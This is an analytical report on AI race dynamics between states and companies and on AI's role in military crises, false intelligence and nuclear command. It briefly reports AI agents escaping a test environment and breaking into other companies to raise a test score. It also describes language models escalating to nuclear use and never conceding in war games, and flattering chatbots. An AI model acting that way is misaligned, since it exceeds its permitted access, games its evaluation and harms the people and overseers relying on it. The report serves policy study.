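Abraham and her co-authors also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Each round brings ordinary benefits from AI as well as a chance of AGI. In the first table, rushing against a careful rival gains a country 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country will still prefer to be careful if careful development earns it at least 1.1 more per round than rushing would. If the chance is 50%, careful development has to earn at least 10 more. Restraint is therefore easier when both countries think AGI is probably some way off. Each can also threaten to rush for ever if the other cheats, but the threat works only if they can detect cheating.

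In their model, Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and that two countries rushing do no more harm than one. They acknowledge that changing either assumption could change the game. In these examples, if a second country's rush added more than 20 to the harm, that country's best reply to a reckless rival would be to stay careful.

### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to race to build superintelligence usually argue that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that China knows this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both claims for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would then be self-defeating.

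If superintelligence really can overpower a nuclear state, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- China does not understand what superintelligence could do. But then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to.
- The project stays secret. This is unlikely for something so large, and if Chinese spies can follow it they can also steal from it, which would destroy the American lead.
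- China expects to win, so it has no reason to attack. But then the race is close, and the United States has no time to spare for safety.

A state that won the race would still have to control the AI it had built. Gaining an advantage over every other army and AI system would probably require extremely rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would give a few people overwhelming power at home, which would make a coup easier. If the United States raced to protect its democracy from China, it could lose that democracy to such a coup.

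Katzke and Futerman think that states face a trust dilemma. They assign a state a payoff of 10 if both it and its rival hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same, so even weak evidence of the rival's restraint would be enough.

That low figure depends heavily on the value assigned to holding back while the rival races. If that value is −20 instead of 0, the required chance rises to 72%. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a state concerned with survival regards being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. They would answer that a rival who raced alone would probably lose control or start a war, so racing alongside it would gain little. The disagreement is over whether losing to a rival is much worse than a disaster that strikes everyone.

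They also give an example in which racing makes sense. In it, the United States believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that China will, with results just as bad for Americans. A state that wants to survive will build superintelligence. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it from 20% to 5% would reverse the decision.

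The argument is strong against anyone who confidently holds both assumptions, because the power that makes the race worth winning also makes it dangerous. It applies much less to a government that expects only gradual gains in wealth and military strength. Such a government isn't seeking a weapon that would frighten China into war, and it can compete without believing that everything depends on being first. The danger of concentrated power may also fail to deter a leader who expects to hold that power.

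### How racing affects safety

Military programmes already cut tests to save time. In April 2000, a V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, crashed and killed 19 people. Scharre recounts that the programme, under schedule pressure, had carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of the aerodynamic effect that caused the crash. The pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, but a race between states would add more pressure.

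*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

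The teams also differ from real companies in having a single, common level of enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With μ set at 2, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
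| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this table, the danger rises with more teams, more enmity and, less obviously, more information. When every team's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster, because it knows that any more caution would let the runner-up overtake it. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has less reason to cut safety, because it has no particular rival to fear. Doing so would improve its chance of winning only a little, and it would bear the extra risk whenever it won.

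However, adding teams can slightly lower the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. For example, with μ (the importance of skill) at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the danger from 4.7% to 4.0%. When skill matters little and enmity is low, making every team's capability public can also be safer than letting each team know only its own.

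The result about information counts against Kreps's hope that openness would make fast progress safer, though she was concerned with a different danger, that a state would misjudge its rival and attack it. An inspection could calm a government if it showed that its rival was far behind, but the government might decide to skip a month of tests if it learned that the rival was only a month behind.

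In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for racing partly because a healthy lead would let the United States give up some of it for the sake of safety. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports him, since in it a leader with a bigger lead takes fewer risks. But the model assigns capability at random, whereas a real state has to build its lead, perhaps by cutting corners. The state would then have to choose to use that lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would.

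Later work makes the value of a lead less certain. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states whose knowledge grows over time. In each period, a state can wait until it understands a new technology better, or deploy either a powerful, risky version or a weaker, safer one. A state may deploy early to stop its rival from doing something more reckless.

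The danger depends on how far behind the weaker state is and how much it fears losing. A state that is hopelessly behind has no reason to gamble, and two level states can each hope to win without cutting corners on safety. But a hostile state that is just far enough behind to lose if both are careful may cut corners, and the leader may do so in response. In that case, the risk falls if the weaker state catches up. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the weaker state is very far behind, catching up raises the risk.

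American restrictions on chip sales to China could therefore increase the risk of an accident that harms both countries if they leave China slightly behind and badly frightened, but reduce it if they leave China very far behind. A government cannot use the model to determine which situation it is in.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. Suppose a state can deploy a weak system with a 10% chance of disaster or a strong one with a 40% chance, and prefers the weak one. If researchers cut the strong system's risk to 20%, the state might switch to it, doubling the risk of disaster. If they cut it to 5% instead, the state could switch and everyone would be safer. Modest safety improvements are most likely to backfire between states that are not very hostile. Bitter enemies may already be willing to use the strong system, so making it any safer helps.

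### Whether states are racing now

American officials talk as if they were in a race. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and sets global dominance in AI as the goal. Vice President J. D. Vance has warned that if America pauses to work on safety, it could end up enslaved to Chinese AI. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Both men are arguing for the trade of safety for speed that the formal models describe.

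The US government's actions are less consistent. The commission could only make a recommendation, and Katzke and Futerman judged a month later that the idea of a race to superintelligence had so far had little influence on military or industrial policy. A racing state would also try to slow its rival, but the US has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and his co-authors add that neither country shows the secrecy that surrounded the first nuclear weapons.

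The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is weaker still. Rendall and his co-authors find that, at least in public, China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China being in such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Abraham and colleagues also cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. China specialists have told Congress much the same.

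China is competing hard all the same. Its government has invested heavily in making advanced chips. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek matched the approach within four months. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models and train their own models on the answers. Companies that only wanted to sell good products cheaply would do the same, so the companies' conduct is weak evidence of what the Chinese government wants.

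Public evidence could also miss a secret programme, and Beijing's aims may change as AI improves. For now, though, the two countries appear to be competing broadly and intensely over technology, and one government describes its own policy as a race. This competition could become a race without either side planning it.

### Rivalry between companies

The clearest race today is between companies, most of them American. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers, investors and researchers, and would do so even if China had no AI industry. The RAND model leaves out this competition by assuming that governments guide their companies' choices.

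Races between states differ from races between companies because a government can make rules for every company on its territory. After automated trading caused sudden crashes in share prices, financial regulators introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading for everyone when prices move too quickly, so no trader has to stop alone. The United States could bind its AI companies in the same way, but nobody can impose a rule on both the United States and China, so they would have to agree to one.

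Some people inside the companies now want help to slow down. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident led OpenAI to pause its own model training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

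A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*). They wanted the ability to slow down but did not demand an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed that aim in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

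Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He opposes a general pause, and still worries that if careful developers simply stop, authoritarian states will end up with the technology. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes American legislation that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

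Rivalry between states limits such plans, as a rough calculation shows. If China's best models are six months behind America's, and American progress stopped completely during each wait, a single wait would use up between a third and a half of the lead. At the recent pace of a doubling every 3.6 months, a rival that kept going would improve by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.8 in that time. The actual loss would be smaller, because American companies could continue other research and Chinese companies that copy American models would have less to copy. But the United States could not wait many times without losing its lead unless China slowed down too. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to use a dialogue planned for September 2026 to begin discussing how both might moderate the pace of AI development.

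### How talk of a race can start one

Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race may create one. American officials say that they are racing for dominance, Chinese officials respond by investing more, and the Americans take this as proof that they were right. Rendall and his co-authors likewise warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. Technology companies do much of the lobbying that promotes this idea, which they can use to argue against regulation.

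The effect of talk about racing depends on which game the states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma both sides would rush anyway, so a speech about racing changes little. In a trust dilemma it could be decisive. In the second RAND table, a country stays careful only if it sees at least a 67% chance that its rival will too. If Chinese leaders put that chance at 75%, and speeches in Washington lowered it to 60%, they would start to rush even though the technology and its dangers had not changed.

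The argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that American speeches have changed Chinese policy. Chinese leaders can also see American data centres and export controls, and would still draw conclusions from them even if every official in Washington stopped using the word "race". Softer language would help most if American policy gave Chinese leaders reason to believe it.

Arbel and Tokson also doubt that racing gains a state much, because knowledge of AI spreads easily. In 2017 Google published the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. A state that speeds up therefore also speeds up its rivals. Leads have lasted for decades in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, but those depend on factories and manufacturing skill that are hard to copy. AI that improves itself could also give a state a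 lasting lead. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns to prevent this, but they wrote six months before METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic.

A state will race if its leaders believe that coming first matters enormously and that a rival is trying to do so, even if no one has a lead or has made a breakthrough. The size of any lead affects how states race, since a state just behind a hostile rival has the most reason to cut corners. The faster AI advances, the more ground a state loses with each month of caution. How advanced AI already is matters mainly because it can make the end of the race look close.

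Expectations about the date therefore matter more to racing than to most other parts of the concern. *Against racing to AGI* describes a case for racing that starts by assuming AGI is feasible soon. In the repeated RAND game, restraint is harder when AGI could arrive in the next round. A government that expects AGI in 2060 has little reason to skip safety tests in 2027. But in 2058, if it still expects AGI in 2060 and still thinks the winner will take everything, it will have the same reasons to race as a government today that expects AGI in 2028.

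## Speed, error and escalation in a crisis

A race can leave two states armed and suspicious without leading either to attack. A confrontation between them could still become a war that neither government chose if leaders ran out of time, believed something false or lost control of their own forces. AI already in use could contribute to all three: it can leave leaders less time to decide, it can produce wrong or forged information, and some systems are authorised to act without human approval.

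AI that advises causes different problems from AI that acts. The first kind produces a report, a warning or a list of targets, and a person decides what to do about it. The second kind carries out the decision itself, like a drone that chooses and attacks its own target. The difference shrinks when the person has little time or no other source of information. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had the authority to hold fire but only about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing the jet's two airmen.

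### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, AI that only gave advice nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The report caused immediate alarm because the United States had gone to war partly over Iran's nuclear programme.

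*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's account of how the error arose. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, a familiar format that apparently made it look like ordinary analysis.

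American forces prepared to intercept the ship. No technical safeguard caught the chatbot's mistake, but officials still had time to look more closely at the intelligence behind the report. They discovered the error and called off the operation just before it was to begin.

CNN's story rests on four anonymous sources. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), all four described a plan to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, along with another source, said that military aircraft were already in the air. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find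 out what the ship was actually carrying.

One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The headlines of Slashdot and Biddle (2026), *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, both stated the claim about war as fact. But for a war to start, the Americans would have had to board the ship, China would have had to respond with force, and both would then have had to keep fighting.

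Two earlier American mistakes suggest that these steps were unlikely. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found nothing. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence officers had the wrong address for a Yugoslav arms agency, and three Chinese journalists died. China was furious both times but did not fight. Forcibly boarding a ship during a war might have been more dangerous than the 1993 inspection, and China is much stronger now. Still, the incident is better evidence that AI can cause a military confrontation than that it nearly caused a war.

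The two precedents also show that intelligence agencies can make such mistakes without AI. AI may make them more common, because one analyst can now produce a polished report without the colleagues who might once have questioned it. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* describes a Pentagon strategy, released in January, to put leading AI models in the hands of three million civilian and military staff at every classification level. According to Schuler, military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI output.

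Biddle objects that the technology industry worries about AI escaping human control but pays little attention to a case in which a person was supervising it throughout. He is right that supervision did not prevent the error, since the analyst in charge of the chatbot apparently did not check its answer against the manifest.

### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They received advice that they were told came from either a human analyst or an AI system, and the researchers measured how the advice affected their answers.

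Participants who knew least about AI slightly distrusted it, while those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much. The bias levelled off among those who knew the most. A brief introduction to AI might therefore make some people less careful than no introduction, which is a reason for concern about giving AI to three million staff quickly. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, so the experiment can't show how often a trained officer would accept a false warning, or whether a superior would catch the mistake.

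Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at Wharton, a business school, found that people spent less and less time checking language models' answers, and relied on those answers even when they knew they were wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots that flatter their users give them false confidence and reinforce what they already believe. An analyst who is already suspicious of a ship is especially vulnerable, because a chatbot that confirms the suspicion seems to provide a second opinion.

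### Forgeries, and doubts about the truth

The error about the ship occurred without any enemy action, but an enemy could also plant false information deliberately, and AI makes this much easier. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads Special Operations Command, discussed the problem in August 2026, a month before the public learned of the mistake by one of his command's analysts. In Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, he describes pranks in which his staff made fakes that outsiders probably could not have spotted.

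Even a crude forgery can provoke a nuclear threat. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read a fabricated news article in which an Israeli politician threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Asif publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. Israel replied that the quotation was fictitious, and the exchange ended there. The two countries were not in a confrontation at the time, so Israel had time to correct the mistake.

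A forgery could do more harm inside a government than on a news site, because fewer people would see it and be able to expose it. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that an adversary could fabricate statements by senior leaders or use language models to corrupt a military's internal messages. He led Project Maven, the programme behind the targeting system used against Iran.

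The spread of forgeries can also make leaders doubt genuine messages. Suppose a missile goes off course and the president of the country that launched it sends a video message explaining that it was an accident. If the other side's intelligence service has seen dozens of convincing fakes that month, it may advise its leaders to ignore the message. A secure hotline would help, but the leaders would still have to believe what they heard on it. An American counter-intelligence official told Defense One that every source of information will become increasingly suspect.

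These warnings are officials' judgements, and the officials cite no forgery that has caused a military crisis. AI can also help governments find out the truth. Bradley says special forces can now carry out missions they could not have attempted years ago, because AI gathers and analyses intelligence faster. He points to the rescue of an American pilot from behind enemy lines in April as the kind of operation that depends on many units sharing one up-to-date picture of events.

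### Less time to decide

Officials were able to correct the error about the Chinese ship partly because cargo ships are slow. At 15 knots, a ship travels about 28 kilometres in an hour, so taking an hour to check the evidence makes little difference. A missile warning allows far less time. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and a government needs 5 minutes to confirm the launch, 5 to bring its leaders together and 10 to send out and execute an order. That leaves 10 minutes to decide, or none if the missile takes only 20 minutes.

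AI could give some of this time back. Horowitz notes that software might recognise a launch faster than people can. In this example, confirming the launch in 2 minutes instead of 5 would give leaders 13 minutes to decide instead of 10. However, the extra time helps only if leaders use it to think. Armed forces usually want faster systems so they can act before the enemy does, which leaves the enemy less time as well.

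The war with Iran opened with a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. A team of 20 people working without a break could spend about 29 minutes of one person's time on each. Planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war, when they had more time to check them, but they can't do this for targets that appear during the fighting.

Horowitz describes how such a pace could increase the danger of nuclear war. A government might fear losing a conventional war so quickly that it would have no time for a considered decision about its nuclear weapons. It might then prepare to launch on warning or give local commanders permission to fire. Time pressure also makes people rely on intuition instead of careful reasoning.

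He also gives a counterargument. Governments already include conventional defeat in their nuclear plans, so a fast defeat would not necessarily cause panic. This is less reassuring where conventional and nuclear forces share communications, because an attack meant to slow an army could also cut links to nuclear weapons. The defender would then have only minutes to work out what the attacker intended.

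### Machines that respond to each other

In 2011, two sellers on Amazon used software to price the same book about the biology of flies. One program kept its price just below its rival's, and the other set its price at 1.27 times its rival's. Every round of adjustments therefore raised both prices by about 27%, until one copy cost $23.7 million. Each program followed its owner's rule, but neither owner had considered how the two rules would interact.

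Military systems could interact in the same way. Suppose two navies send out patrol drones, each programmed to respond to an approach by moving slightly closer than the other side did. Both rules look cautious, but together they lead to a collision. If the drones react in seconds, officers on both sides may learn of the encounter only after it is over. The navies can't test for this in advance, because neither will show its rules to the other.

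The comparison is imperfect, because the booksellers had little reason to watch their prices closely. A navy could forbid its drones to approach within a certain distance or require them to call an officer first. Horowitz expects leaders to want such limits, since they dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates. But The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that American defence and intelligence agencies have already spent billions of dollars on AI, for uses that include weapons that could work with less human control. Jamming increases the pressure to reduce that control, because a drone that has lost contact with its operator must either act alone or stop being useful.

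### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers have tested what language models do when they play the leaders of countries. The early results are now of historical interest, because the models were far weaker than today's. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues ran simulations with eight imaginary countries, all controlled by copies of the same model. Over 14 turns, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began without a crisis.

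All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Escalation arose between copies of a model even without a crisis to start it. This does not show how a government would behave, because no government lets a language model set its foreign policy unsupervised.

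*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with human experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Teams drawn from 214 national security specialists played the crisis, and the models then simulated such teams. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but the models could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Describing the imaginary players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices. A government that used these models to predict how a particular rival would respond could therefore be badly misled. However, the experts knew that nobody would die, so their choices are only a partial guide to how real leaders would act.

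Newer models still escalate. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose an action. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program simulated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side whose action had been changed knew it was an accident.

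Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, so it took a side 14 times. The table shows how many times it reached each level of violence. Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten an enemy's homeland.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack, or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
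|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of all choices.

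Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use nuclear weapons. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, but in only one of the six without. In one game, Claude was well ahead with one turn left and mistook GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios might explain part of the difference.

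The rules may also have encouraged violence. Every game produced a winner, a model that started a nuclear war risked nothing worse than losing the game, and one of the fictional leaders was designed to take risks. The results therefore cannot be used to estimate how likely a real government is to use nuclear weapons. They are more informative about the advice models might give. If an AI adviser never suggests a concession, leaders who rely on it may overlook a way out of a crisis, particularly if a deadline leaves them no time to ask anyone else. Newer models, or the same models with different instructions, might give better advice, and an adviser's tendencies matter only to the extent that leaders follow its advice.

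### Nuclear warning and command

Nuclear forces have used automation since the 1960s, and their computers have raised false alarms. In November 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked satellites and radars, which showed nothing. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead of an attack. He later explained that a real attack would hardly have begun with so few missiles.

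Horowitz worries that AI could remove such a person from the process, or leave the person in place but less willing to doubt the machine. An AI warning system would also have to be trained on simulated attacks, because there have been no large nuclear attacks to learn from. It might perform well in every simulation and still fail when something unexpected happened, as the Soviet system did when sunlight reflected off clouds.

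A simple calculation shows why independent checks are valuable. Suppose a sensor always detects a real attack but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on any given day.

| Situation | Chance of an attack that day, before any alarm | Chance that the attack is real, after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, quiet day | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| Two independent sensors, quiet day | 1 in a million | 50% |
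| Two sensors that share a tenth of their false alarms, quiet day | 1 in a million | 1% |
| One sensor, severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 50% |

A second sensor makes an alarm far more convincing only if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. If the same AI processes both feeds, it can make the same mistake about both. Officers who still assumed the sensors were independent would then put the chance of attack at 50% when it was really 1%. The last row shows why a crisis is so dangerous: the sensor is as reliable as before, but leaders have good reason to take an alarm more seriously.

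Much of the AI that could influence a nuclear decision lies outside the nuclear command system. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command and communications. These connect to far more ordinary sensors, intelligence databases and networks. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command system, but he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. By 2026 the Arms Control Association was describing a race to build AI into nuclear command and control itself. Either way, promises to keep people in charge of nuclear launches would not prevent an error that began outside the command system.

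The case of the Chinese ship illustrates Shanahan's concern. A chatbot unconnected to nuclear command produced a claim about nuclear weapons, and the claim spread through the military without a clear sign of its source. In a more serious crisis, a chatbot might report that a rival was moving warheads to its launchers, and a president could then make a decision about nuclear weapons without knowing that AI had shaped the evidence. Shanahan adds that a state could alarm its rivals merely by seeming to give AI a role in its nuclear forces.

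A state might want its rivals to believe that automated systems back its nuclear threats. Payne cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that this can make the threats more credible, because people have less opportunity to change their minds. But it would also be harder for people to stop a response to a false alarm.

Better analysis could instead make nuclear forces safer. Computers don't get tired or angry, and AI could check an alarm within seconds against weather data, radar and recent enemy movements. It might have recognised that reflected sunlight caused the 1983 alarm. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning and the safety of warheads, but he thinks the risks outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in them. Horowitz points out that armed forces want their systems to work, test them rigorously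 and have strong reasons to keep control of their most destructive weapons.

The effect on safety depends on how people respond to the improvement. Suppose a warning system raises ten false alarms a year and its operators catch 99% of them. One false alarm then gets past them every ten years. If AI reduces false alarms to one a year, but the operators come to trust the system and catch only 80%, one gets past them every five years, which doubles the risk. If they still caught more than 90%, the risk would fall. Nobody knows the real figures, and Horowitz says there is too little evidence to settle whether AI will make nuclear forces more or less stable.

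### How capable the AI has to be

None of these dangers requires AGI. A chatbot available in spring 2026 was enough to send American forces after a Chinese ship, and the Patriot battery of 2003 had nothing like a modern language model. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, conclude from the war with Iran that AI is already central to American warfighting. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, armed forces would still have systems that make mistakes and staff who don't always notice those mistakes.

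More capable AI could increase the danger or reduce it. Analysts would quickly learn to check a chatbot that was wrong one time in three. If it was wrong only one time in 300, they might stop checking, and an organisation that produced 3,000 reports a month would send out ten false ones. Horowitz describes a cycle in which people expect too much of a new technology, then trust it less than it deserves, and eventually learn what it can do. Rapid progress could interrupt this learning, because staff who had discovered the weaknesses of one model would soon be using another.

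These risks do not depend on either side having a lead in AI. Two equally matched states could misread each other, and a state without advanced AI could be harmed by a rival's mistake. People who expect AGI in 2060, or never, therefore have as much reason to worry about a false report in the next crisis as people who expect it in 2027. This argument assumes that armed forces will keep giving AI new tasks faster than they learn to check its work, which is a prediction about institutions and could be wrong.

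## From instability to catastrophe

A false report or a blockade can bring two nuclear powers into confrontation, but so far every such confrontation has ended short of catastrophe. How far short depends on the death toll used to define a catastrophe. Maas and colleagues use a threshold of one million deaths. That falls between the two figures in an older definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, under which an event that killed 10,000 people might not count as a global catastrophe, while one that killed 10 million would. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents in which nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years.

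A war can be terrible and still fall below both lines. The Korean War killed at least two million people, but nearly all of them died in one country. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed perhaps 200,000, so even the use of nuclear weapons is not always a catastrophe in this sense. A catastrophe can also happen without nuclear weapons, which caused well under 1% of the deaths in the Second World War.

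Human extinction would require far more destruction. Even the worst famine estimates for a nuclear war leave about a billion people alive. RAND researchers who looked for ways AI might cause extinction through nuclear war found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints", according to a passage from their May 2025 report quoted by The Sociable. The online essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* also says most people and most technology would probably survive, but warns that the surviving powers might be more hostile and rush to build powerful AI with less care. They might instead turn against dangerous technology altogether, and no precedent shows which is more likely.

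### Where crises stop

For a tense relationship to end in a nuclear catastrophe, several things usually have to happen in turn:

1. A dispute becomes a confrontation between armed forces.
2. One side kills members of the other's forces.
3. The fighting continues instead of ending in a ceasefire.
4. Someone uses a nuclear weapon.
5. The other side answers, and the exchange grows until it destroys cities.

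Most crises stop at the first or second step. In October 1961 American and Soviet tanks faced each other across a Berlin checkpoint for about 16 hours and then withdrew. During the Cuban missile crisis a year later, a Soviet missile shot down an American aircraft and killed its pilot, but President Kennedy did not retaliate. India and Pakistan reached the third step in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. They fought for weeks in the mountains of Kashmir, but India ordered its aircraft not to cross the line that divides the territory. No war between nuclear powers has gone further. A false alarm could skip the first three steps, which is why errors in warning systems cause so much concern.

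Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts how likely various events were before 2030, and how much each would change their estimate of the probability of a catastrophe by 2045. The last column below multiplies the group's median estimate of that probability, 5%, by the median change. The result is only a rough guide, because different experts answered different questions.

| Event before 2030 | Chance of the event | Change in the risk of catastrophe | Implied chance of catastrophe by 2045 |
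|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 times | 12% |
| Fighting between China and the US kills 500 | 10% | 1.8 times | 9% |
| Fighting between Russia and the US kills 500 | 5% | 3.1 times | 16% |
| A state launches nuclear weapons, wrongly believing it is under attack | 1.3% | 3 times | 15% |
| A state deliberately launches a nuclear attack | 1% | 4 times | 20% |

On these figures, even a deliberate nuclear attack would leave about an 80% chance of avoiding a catastrophe. But the experts disagreed widely. A quarter would raise their estimate of the risk by half or less after such an attack, and another quarter would multiply it by more than 31. Nobody can say which group understands escalation better, because there has been no case since 1945 to learn from.

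The median participant would not change the estimate at all if missile submarines became easier to detect. This counts against the fear that AI would lead directly to war by exposing nuclear forces.

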